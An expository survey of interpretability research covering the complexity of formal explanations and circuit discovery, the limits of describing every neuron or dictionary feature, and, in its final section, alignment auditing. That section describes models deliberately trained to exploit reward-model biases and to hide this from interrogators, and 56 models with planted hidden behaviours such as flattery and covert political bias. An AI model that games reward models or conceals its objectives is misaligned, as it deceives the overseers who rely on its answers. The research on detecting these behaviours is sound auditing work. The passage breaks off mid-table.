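Whether local or global explanations are harder to compute depends on the question. A feature is necessary for a prediction if every sufficient set contains it. In a neural network, an analyst can test this for one input by changing the feature and running the network again, but testing it for all inputs is coNP-complete. A feature is redundant if no minimal sufficient set contains it. Testing this in a neural network is coNP-complete for all inputs, and for one input it is complete for a class on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. For each of the three types of model, counting how many combinations of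 the remaining features preserve the prediction is in the same complexity class whether the question is local or global.

### Explanations that allow exceptions

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, make explanations smaller by letting them fail some of the time. The local score of a set S is

v(S, x) = Pr[f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S],

the probability that a random input z gets the same prediction as x if it agrees with x on S. The global score is the average of v(S, x) over inputs x. A set qualifies as an explanation if its score is at least some threshold δ, and setting δ to 1 brings back the strict definitions.

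In the lending example, if all combinations of features are equally likely, the model approves three-quarters of applicants. For an approved applicant with both debts and a guarantor, the local score is therefore 75 per cent with no features fixed. Fixing only the debts lowers it to 50 per cent, and fixing the guarantor as well raises it to 100 per cent. Because a larger set of fixed features can have a lower score, an analyst who drops features one at a time may stop too early. The global score is 62.5 per cent with nothing fixed, 75 per cent with either feature fixed and 100 per cent with both. Bassan and colleagues prove that adding a feature never lowers the global score, so dropping features one at a time always leads to a minimal global set.

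If δ is 75 per cent, however, {debts} and {guarantor} are both minimal, so the global explanation is no longer unique. Larger models can have exponentially many minimal sets.

If the analyst computes the scores on a finite dataset, finding a minimal global set takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network, but finding a minimal local set is still NP-hard for neural networks. The paper also shows that, if the features are independent, a simple search can find a global contrastive set whose size is within a factor of the smallest that grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size. For one input, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any such factor unless P = NP.

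These explanations are global only on average, so a set that scores 99 per cent can fail completely on the rare inputs an auditor may care about most. A finite dataset can also make the score misleading. If no two images in the dataset have the same values at a few particular pixels, that set of pixels scores 100 per cent even if the model makes little use of them.

### Searching for circuits

These results all concern parts of the input, and none shows which parts of the network produce the output. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied that problem in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, for networks made up entirely of MLP layers. They treat each neuron as a component and call a circuit sufficient if it gives the same output as the full network when all other neurons are removed. The table shows some of their results, where k is the maximum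 number of neurons.

| What the analyst looks for | One input or a few known inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit of at most k neurons | NP-complete | Complete for the second level |
| At most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most k neurons that produce a chosen output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most k neurons that overlap with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
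| Whether the output survives the removal of any k neurons from a chosen group | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be essential to it | Polynomial | Open |
| Neurons active on one set of examples and inactive on another | Polynomial | Open |

Sufficient circuits are harder to check globally than locally, as is usually believed. An analyst can check a circuit on one input by running it once, but checking it on all inputs requires searching for a counterexample. An explanation based on input features requires this search even locally, because it has to hold for every value of the remaining features. Circuits also need not be unique, as Méloux and colleagues showed with a small XOR network.

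Accepting an approximate answer doesn't make the first four tasks in the table easier. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within any percentage the analyst chooses. They also rule out several methods that are allowed occasional errors. Even when the search is limited to shallow networks or small circuits, a general method probably can't avoid the rapid growth in the number of sets to test.

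The sixth row of the table describes a quasi-minimal circuit, which Adolfi and colleagues propose as a practical alternative. The analyst puts the neurons in any order and tests whether the network still gives the right output without the first half. The next test removes more neurons if it does and fewer if it doesn't. The search stops when the network works without the first m neurons but fails without the first m + 1. Neuron m + 1 is essential to the circuit that remains. A network with 1,000 neurons needs only ten tests, but the circuit may still contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing useful.

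Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC, the automated search that Conmy and colleagues applied to GPT-2 small, mostly finds circuits of this kind. This would explain why its circuits often contain unnecessary parts, vary with the settings and fail outside the prompts used to find them. The explanation is plausible because ACDC tests each edge only once and runs in polynomial time. But its results would also vary if the network contained several circuits for the same task.

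### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four meanings of "minimal" with a network of six nodes. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and its nodes are

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0,

where ⊕ is XOR. The output is the XOR of all six nodes. Since any value XORed with itself is 0, v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, so the output is x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here only if it also outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs.

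| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example | Why it meets no stricter requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some node breaks the circuit | All six nodes | Removing v₆ changes nothing |
| One-step minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} | Removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is enough |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | {v₂, v₄} | {v₁} does the same with one node |
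| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit is smaller | {v₁} | This is the strictest requirement |

Hadad and colleagues call one-step minimality "local" minimality, but "local" here does not refer to explaining one input. Their example of a quasi-minimal circuit is the first five nodes. That circuit is also one-step minimal, because removing any one of the five nodes breaks it.

The network also shows how circuits differ from sets of input features. It depends only on the input feature x₂, so {x₂} is the only minimal global sufficient reason. But it has five subset-minimal circuits, all correct on every input: {v₁} and the four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅.

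Stronger guarantees take more checks. For n components, the halving search takes about log₂ n checks to find a quasi-minimal circuit. A single pass that tries to remove each component once takes n checks. Repeating the pass until nothing more can be removed guarantees a one-step minimal circuit, but takes n(n + 1)/2 checks in the worst case. For 72 components, the three methods take about 7, 72 and up to 2,628 checks. In the six-node network, repeated passes remove only v₆, because shrinking the circuit further requires removing two nodes at once.

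A single pass finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components can never break a faithful one. The six-node network lacks this property, since {v₁} is faithful and {v₁, v₂} is not. Hadad and colleagues show that a stricter test of faithfulness can guarantee this property. Under this test, the circuit must match the network on every input in some range, whatever values the removed components take within a range at least as wide. Returning a component to the circuit then only reduces the number of values that can vary. Their proof assumes that the removed components can take any mixture of values from different inputs. This assumption is strong because in a real network all the activations come from the same input.

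With this property, a smallest circuit can be found the same way as {2,4} in the earlier example. Hadad and colleagues call a group of components a blocking set if removing it from the full network breaks the behaviour. Every faithful circuit must include at least one member of every blocking set. If the blocking sets include {1,2}, {2,3,4} and {4,5,6}, a faithful circuit needs at least two components. Finding a smallest set that includes a member of every blocking set is also NP-complete, but existing solvers often handle it well.

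### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues tested their methods on four small image networks with 8 to 72 components, which were either neurons or filters (units that detect one pattern across an image). They used three images for each circuit. An ordinary search checked candidate circuits only on those images and took less than a second on average. The verified search proved at every step that the circuit's output would stay within a set tolerance of the network's output for every small change to the pixels. The table gives averages over at least 100 circuits per network.

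| Network's task | Size, ordinary search | Ordinary circuits that held for all small changes | Size, verified search | Time, verified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

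All the verified circuits held for all small changes. The low percentages for ordinary circuits partly reflect the strict criterion. On the digits task, 73 per cent of ordinary circuits passed when they only had to keep the correct digit ahead of the runner-up by half the original margin.

Circuits were also sensitive to the values that replaced the removed components. When the ordinary search used zeros or averages, only 33 to 63 per cent of the circuits it found stayed within tolerance across the full range of replacement values. A search that verified this range found circuits of similar size, and all of them stayed within tolerance.

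In a smaller experiment with single images of digits, blocking sets gave a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. The one-pass search sometimes found a circuit of exactly this size, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists in those cases.

These guarantees are global in that they hold for every input in a stated domain, but the domain is only a small region around three images. Widening it made the circuits much larger. When the allowed pixel change for digits rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the average verified circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the network's 30-odd neurons. For the taxiing network, doubling the allowed change produced circuits that averaged 7.9 of the 8 filters. The one-pass search may not find the smallest circuits, but the trend suggests that a circuit faithful over a wide enough domain could include nearly the whole network, just as a global set of input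 features can include nearly every feature.

### What hardness means for trained networks

The hardness results show that, under standard assumptions, no method can be both fast and correct on every network, but a particular network may still be easy to explain. For example, finding numbers that add up to a target is easy when they are all small whole numbers. A linear model with small whole-number weights is therefore easy to explain globally, even though the general problem is coNP-complete.

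Trained networks might also have a structure that makes them easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, since existing searches often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. That evidence is indirect, because the searches may be poor.

A problem's complexity class also affects which tools an analyst can use. Finding a small circuit for one input is NP-complete, so an analyst can translate it into a standard logic problem and use solvers that work reasonably well in practice. No such efficient translation exists for circuits that must be faithful on all inputs, unless the second level of the polynomial hierarchy is no harder than NP. Even a polynomial-time method can be too slow. For example, a search that needs n² checks would need 10¹² checks for a million neurons.

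The results also depend on what counts as a correct answer. Most of the proofs about circuits require the output to match exactly, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest that allowing small differences might make some problems easier. Their theorems are about MLPs, but transformers contain MLP layers, so searching for neuron-level circuits in a transformer is likely to be similarly difficult.

No fast search can guarantee finding the smallest circuit, or one that is faithful on every input, so a claim to have found one needs evidence about that particular network. The accuracy proofs by Gross and colleagues and the verified image circuits both provide such evidence. Current verifiers can handle image networks with millions of parameters, but Hadad and colleagues say transformers remain a major challenge.

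## Describing every neuron or feature of a large model

Nobody can yet prove much about how a large language model behaves on every possible input. An auditor could try something less strict, which is to list everything the model represents and search the list for anything dangerous, such as a feature for deceiving users. If the search found nothing, the auditor would conclude that the model was safe. Researchers call this hope enumerative safety. It depends on four premises:

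- The list is complete, so everything the model represents has an entry.
- The entries are the units that the model actually computes with.
- The label on each entry is accurate.
- Anything dangerous is visible in a single entry.

An empty search result is reassuring only if all four are true. For example, a search of a complete list can still miss a dangerous entry if its label is vague. Most attempts so far have listed either the features in a sparse dictionary or the model's own neurons.

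### What sparse dictionaries leave out

A sparse dictionary with n features rewrites an activation vector x as

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + e,

where each d is a feature's direction, each a is its strength (usually zero), and e is the part that the dictionary fails to reproduce. Only the features have entries in the list. The remainder can be substantial. It was 21.7 per cent for the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder, and it accounted for nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words of the malware request that Haiku refused.

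The list can be incomplete even if the average error is small. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 100 million and makes up half of the squared length of the activation there. Leaving it out raises the average error by only about 0.0000005 per cent, so training creates almost no pressure to include it.

Larger dictionaries can include rarer features, but the number of entries needed rises quickly. As a rough model, suppose the most common feature is active on a tenth of all tokens, the second on a twentieth, and the feature of rank r on a share 0.1/r. A dictionary of the 30 million most common features would stop at those active on one token in 300 million. To reach features ten times rarer, it would need ten times as many entries. Real dictionaries probably need even more, because they use some of the extra entries to split common features into narrower ones, as Ameisen and colleagues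 saw with the contexts in which Haiku outputs "during".

The labels can also miss rare uses of a feature. Neuronpedia has a page for each feature in a dictionary of about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o mini labelled one feature "terms related to poles and pole-like structures". The examples on its page come from 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. If the feature had a second use that came up once in 100 million tokens, the examples would probably not include it.

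### Are dictionary features the right units?

Different dictionaries for the same model often disagree, though they should agree if they recovered the units that the model computes with. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview for general readers, says that different teams mapped the same model and reported different results.

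Some of the disagreement between dictionaries comes from their difference in size. A larger dictionary may have several features for a topic where a smaller one has only one. Both may be describing the same features at different levels of detail, which would make the disagreement less worrying. But the number of entries would then depend on the dictionary as well as the model, and there might be no size at which an auditor could call the list complete.

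Researchers commonly score a feature by having a language model write a label for it and measuring how well the label predicts where the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and found that such scores did not distinguish these transformers from trained ones.

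A likely reason is that text itself has structure. Even a network with random weights produces similar activations each time the word "bank" appears, so an autoencoder can find a direction for it, and the label "the word bank" will predict that direction's activity well. A high score is therefore evidence that the label fits the feature, but not that the network learned or uses the feature, which an analyst has to test by intervening on the network.

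### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids some of these problems by splitting the weights instead of the activations. It writes a weight matrix W as a sum of simpler pieces,

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ,

and searches for pieces such that any one input needs only a few of them. An analyst can then remove the others without changing the output much. In a small example, the rows of each matrix are separated by semicolons:

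[3, 1; 1, 3] = [2, 2; 2, 2] + [1, −1; −1, 1].

For the input (1, 1), the first piece gives (4, 4) and the second gives (0, 0), so only the first affects the output. For (1, −1), the first gives (0, 0) and the second gives (2, −2). Both pieces contribute to every number in the original matrix, so an analyst who examined the two output neurons separately would not see either piece.

If the pieces add up exactly to the original weights, they account for every weight, which is an advantage over a dictionary of activations. But finding the pieces is itself a form of training, and someone still has to work out what each piece does.

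Researchers first applied parameter decomposition to toy networks and only recently to language models. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* by Bushnaq and colleagues in June 2025 and their *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* in May 2026. The second paper appears to be the method's most ambitious application so far.

### The case for going back to neurons

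A model's neurons are a ready-made list of units to describe. An MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so the neurons account for all of it and no dictionary has to be trained. But the list omits attention, so even a perfect description of every neuron would cover only part of the network.

Researchers moved away from neurons because many seemed polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more features than neurons represents unrelated features in the same neurons, which works because those features are seldom active together. The mixture in any one neuron would then be arbitrary, and studying it would reveal little.

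Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, 15 October 2026) argues that the field misread its evidence, which he helped produce. He co-wrote the 2020 paper *Zoom In*, which introduced a standard example of superposition, and in 2023 he started a project at OpenAI that could explain very few of a language model's neurons.

The most famous polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He later qualified the claim in a revision on 30 October, which makes clear that the neuron does detect cats and cars and that they have the V shape in common, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability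 Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalisation. A neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last cases would think the neuron detected an arbitrary mixture.

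His best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. After he changed the architecture but not the size or the training data, he judged 99 to 100 per cent of them easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If superposition were the main cause, those networks should have had the most arbitrary mixtures instead.

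This seriously challenges the earlier interpretation of InceptionV1. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to handle far more rare, specific facts than an image classifier does.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in this model can have a positive or a negative activation. For an input vector x, the activation is

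a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x),

where g and u are learned weights, and SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves large negative ones close to zero. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector. If g · x is 4 and u · x is 2, a is about 7.9. If u · x is −2, a is about −7.9, and the neuron pushes the stream in the opposite direction.

A neuron's positive and negative activations can have different functions, so the audit counts them separately, as two poles. The model has 64 layers with 25,600 MLP neurons each, so it has 3,276,800 poles. The table applies Cammarata's estimated shares to that total.

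| Finding | Share of poles | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% | 2.9 million |
| Two related jobs | About 7% | 229,000 |
| Not yet understood | 2–4% | 66,000–131,000 |

The last row amounts to between 1,000 and 2,000 poles in every layer. That is a small share, but a mechanism usually involves many neurons. The circuits for subject–verb agreement that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B had about 200 neurons. If 3 per cent of a model's poles were unexplained and evenly distributed, a circuit of 200 poles would contain about six unexplained ones. An analyst might still recognise what the circuit does from the other 194. But the unexplained poles may not be evenly distributed, and they could be the ones involved in unusual behaviour.

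Counting poles also makes the result look cleaner than counting neurons would. A neuron that does one thing when positive and an unrelated thing when negative is listed as two poles with one function each. This choice has a good reason, because the two signs have opposite effects on the output, but it affects comparisons with earlier figures.

### What counts as one job

Cammarata says the shares depend on several thresholds, especially how weak an activation the auditor will consider. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. He counts each neuron as having one job with offshoots, but a stricter auditor might count three or four jobs. The auditor faces a similar choice with a neuron that responds to closely related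 idioms in two languages.

The tools can also make a neuron look like a mixture of unrelated functions when it is not. The Titanic neuron looked like one because the tool's interpretation of each activation was based only on the text before it. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". In the sets Cammarata examined more closely, he estimates that about 97 per cent are not arbitrary mixtures for strong activations, though the samples were small. He doubts that any single score matters much, but included one because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

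thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, a long commentary on the essay, quotes a more surprising case. One neuron in a frontier model fired on "pr", on strings of encoded characters in web addresses, and on some Bengali text. Once Cammarata decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, these turned out to involve "pr" as well.

Such cases show that some neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things turn out to have a single function. However, a determined analyst can often find something in common among almost any set of examples, so a proposed function is more convincing when it predicts new cases. The V-shape account is more convincing than a label such as "cats and cars" because it predicts which other objects should activate the neuron and which shapes should inhibit it.

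Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The disagreement is partly about words, since both sides can accept that the Titanic neuron also responds to steam engines. An auditor cares more about whether the neuron's short label would lead them to expect that response.

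### From 1.7 per cent to 90 per cent

As thezvi points out, the new 90 per cent figure doesn't measure the same thing as the 1.7 per cent that Cammarata's project at OpenAI reported in 2023, though news reports compared the two. The earlier project asked GPT-4 to write a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, then tested how well the explanation predicted the neuron's behaviour across a range of activations. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanation captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. The new figure is based on judgements about whether a pole has one main function.

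A fairer comparison uses the same model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70 per cent of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. Most of the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent therefore appears without any change of model, which suggests that it comes from better tools and a more generous criterion, though the sample cannot separate the two.

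### Testing descriptions by prediction

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts.

1. They set the weakest activations to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text.
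2. They traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron's activation and which later neurons used it, then grouped similar patterns into "modes".
3. AI agents experimented on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each.
4. A judge model used the descriptions to predict the neurons' behaviour.

Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' activations raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. This way of counting depends on the computation rather than on a person's judgment of whether two texts are similar, so it partly answers the complaint about loose definitions. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

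Given a description, the judge could distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also simulate strong activations token by token. Substituting the simulated values undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The researchers also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

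These tests are much better than asking whether a label sounds right, but they are easier than an audit because random text is usually about something unrelated. Suppose that a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and that the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time, both on passages where the neuron fires and on passages where it doesn't. In 1,000 passages, the judge would probably flag the one where the neuron fires, along with about 50 where it doesn't. A judge can therefore be 95 per cent accurate on a balanced test even though most of the passages it flags in ordinary use are false alarms.

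The sparsity result also comes from a single model, but *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published under the pseudonym inneratom-ai (2026), covers 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It reports how many neurons each model must keep on each token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An analyst who wants to explain one token therefore has more neurons to go through in a larger model.

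### Labels for what a neuron does

All 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have machine-written descriptions. On automated tests, these descriptions score slightly better than a sample that people wrote, 0.61 compared with 0.55. They describe the text that activates a neuron, which may not reveal how the neuron affects the model's later computation.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in this model that promotes the token "John" both when the model has to name the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's description does not mention John, so an auditor who searched the list of descriptions for that name would miss the neuron, even though the list has an entry for it.

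This neuron seems to mix hacking with the Bible when judged by its inputs, but its output has one simple job. Shone and Dunlap judge neurons by their output and find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's general picture. It also shows that "one job" can mean at least two things, and that a useful inventory would need to record both when a neuron fires and what it adds.

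Dictionary features can also have misleading labels. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that researchers had labelled "God" but that could respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to the label. A search for religion will find such a feature, but researchers can infer little from its being active in a particular answer.

### Danger in combinations of harmless parts

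Even accurate labels would not be enough if danger comes from how the parts of a model work together. Nanda makes this objection in Hindustan Times, where he worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could in principle contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

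Some evidence suggests that ordinary knowledge works in a similar way. Shone and Dunlap found that corrupting a single fact usually means altering many neurons. Most of these neurons represent things related to the fact, so a person who knows where to look can still understand the mechanism. But in a search of the whole list, each neuron would look like a normal part of a model with knowledge of the world.

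Cammarata does not expect a single neuron for deception either. In passages that thezvi quotes, he calls deception a useful starting point but expects the behaviour to have finer parts that nobody will know about without looking. He therefore recommends mapping the whole network before measuring such a fuzzy concept. This departs from the simplest form of enumerative safety, because the auditor would have to understand how the listed neurons or features interact.

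Checking the interactions is much harder than checking the list. The 3.3 million poles in Qwen3-32B form about 5.4 trillion pairs, and a plan could involve more than two poles. A program could skip pairs that are never active together or have no strong connection, as Ameisen and colleagues did with their global weights. This may not be enough, because most of the connections they kept were still hard to understand outside small domains.

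Single neurons can still be useful for narrower tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detect harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Neurons also help auditors find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neither result would be enough to certify that a model is safe.

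### A description too long to read

Even if all these problems were solved and every pole of Qwen3-32B had an accurate 20-word description, the full list would contain about 66 million words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than two years to finish it and would not remember most of it. Critics can therefore object that no description short enough for a person to grasp could capture a model of this size. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes its author's earlier doubt that anyone will ever explain neural networks perfectly "in a way that satisfies human rationality".

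An auditor could search the list of descriptions like a database instead of reading all of it. They could trace the neurons active in one suspicious answer, or ask a language model to go through every entry. This saves reading time, but the result then depends on the search terms, and also on another learned tool if a language model does the reading.

The reply does not help with detail that the descriptions have already lost. The model has about 32 billion weights, or nearly 500 for every word in the list. Much of this detail may not matter for finding out whether the model has learned about a topic, but it could matter a great deal for finding out whether the model will ever act on that knowledge, because that may depend on whether several small contributions together exceed a threshold. A description such as "responds to requests for passwords" does not give the sizes of those contributions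 or the threshold, so the auditor would have to return to the weights or run the model.

Cammarata is more optimistic about explaining large models. He argues that they have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, and that each explanation limits what the neighbouring neurons could be doing, much as a solved crossword clue supplies letters for the others. If neurons do constrain each other this way, understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most for safety. He also suggests, in what he calls a highly speculative step, that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what the field needs. Researchers could test the crossword comparison by hiding the descriptions of some neurons, predicting their functions from the neurons they connect to, and checking whether the predictions improve as more of the network is explained.

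## Auditing a whole model for a hidden objective

An audit can check whether a model has some undesired property without describing every neuron. The auditor does a quick search of the whole model, then looks closely only where that search finds something. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the auditor is itself a language model. Using interpretability tools, it hypothesized that the model under investigation recommended bottled water too often, then tested and confirmed this without having to explain the rest of the network.

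### A model trained to exploit reward models

Researchers need a model with a known fault to test whether such searches work. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained such a model and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what was wrong. They call this an auditing game.

The fault was that the model in the game had learned to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it did so. Developers often train chat models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate sample responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the chat model so that its responses score higher. Reward models are biased in that they give high scores to some things people don't want.

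In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model organism from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They followed the same three stages as the original, with some simplifications.

1. **Knowledge.** They trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases. According to these documents, reward models favour responses that recommend films, use needless decimal places or give a country's population in brackets.
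2. **Exploitation.** They sampled several answers to each prompt, scored each answer by how many relevant biases it exploited, and trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest. Marks and colleagues had used example responses and reinforcement learning here.
3. **Concealment.** An automated interrogator tried to extract confessions, and the researchers trained the model to prefer evasive answers. This fits the objective, because one of the biases in the documents is a severe penalty for admitting that flaws in RLHF affect a model's behaviour.

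The researchers left five biases out of the second stage. The model had read about these biases but had never been rewarded for exploiting them. It still exploited them more often after that stage than before, which suggests that it had learned a general objective as well as separate habits.

### What the auditors could examine

Three of the four teams discovered the objective. Those three could inspect the model's weights and training data, but the fourth could only send it prompts. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team's failure is weak evidence about how much access matters, since the teams also differed in skill and luck.

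Unusual prompts can help because concealment training mostly covers what the model says as the assistant. Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's next message instead, and 1.2 per cent of the samples revealed something about the biases. When the model continued a text that described "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4 per cent of the samples did. At the lower rate, an auditor who drew 100 samples would have about a 70 per cent chance of getting at least one clue, but would still have to recognise it. Both methods failed on the replicated model after concealment training.

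Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues then tried a sparse autoencoder that Goodfire had trained on the original Llama. They summed each feature's activation at the start of the assistant's turn across all the second-stage prompts and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One was active where the model recommended a film, added a decimal place or urged the user to vote, and also on the invented documents, which suggested a possible common cause for several seemingly unrelated oddities.

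The researchers already knew the objective when they found this feature, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know it. In the original Llama, the feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so an auditor who relied on a label based on that text might have overlooked it.

### Where to look when a learned part is missing

Developers use the reward model, a learned component, in training and then leave it out of the finished product. An auditor who examines only the deployed system can see the film recommendations and stray decimals, but not the reward model they were meant to score well with. The network may still contain information about the reward model, which the feature in the replication seems to reflect, but the connection is explicit in the training data. Bricken and colleagues found that their automated auditors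 needed both interpretability tools and a semantic search of the training data, which finds passages by meaning rather than exact wording, to win the game.

Auditors can also examine the reward model. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) have a language model propose possible biases and refine them step by step. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favours responses with redundant spacing or made-up content. An auditor can treat each bias as a prediction about how any chat model trained against that reward model will behave, and then check for that behaviour.

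This approach would not have solved the auditing game, because the biases came from invented documents and no actual reward model had to have them. The chat model's behaviour depended on what it had learned about reward models. An auditor may therefore need to examine the reward model, the training documents and the chat model to explain a single objective.

### Automated auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues built auditors from language models, which can replay a game with no memory of earlier attempts. One of these auditors, the investigator, could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the game 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions, and it often stuck to an early hypothesis.

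Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. If ten independent investigators each had a 13 per cent chance of finding the answer, at least one would find it about 75 per cent of the time, but picking the right report out of ten would still be hard. The researchers caution that they developed and tested the investigator on the same game.

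A second automated auditor searched more broadly by holding hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it also produced many other suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A single auditing game can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some are obvious, such as constant flattery. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or unfailing praise for users who work at Anthropic.

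The researchers planted each of fourteen behaviours in two ways, using either example conversations or 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in a summary of the work that, before any concealment training, the document-trained models confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts and the conversation-trained models on about 9 per cent. The researchers then trained the models to hide the behaviours. The weaker method used examples of evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. Combining each behaviour with each way of planting and hiding it produced 56 models.

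The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. Another language model judged whether any of them was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 audits. It could always chat with the model it was auditing. The table shows how often it succeeded with some of the additional tools.

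| Additional tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
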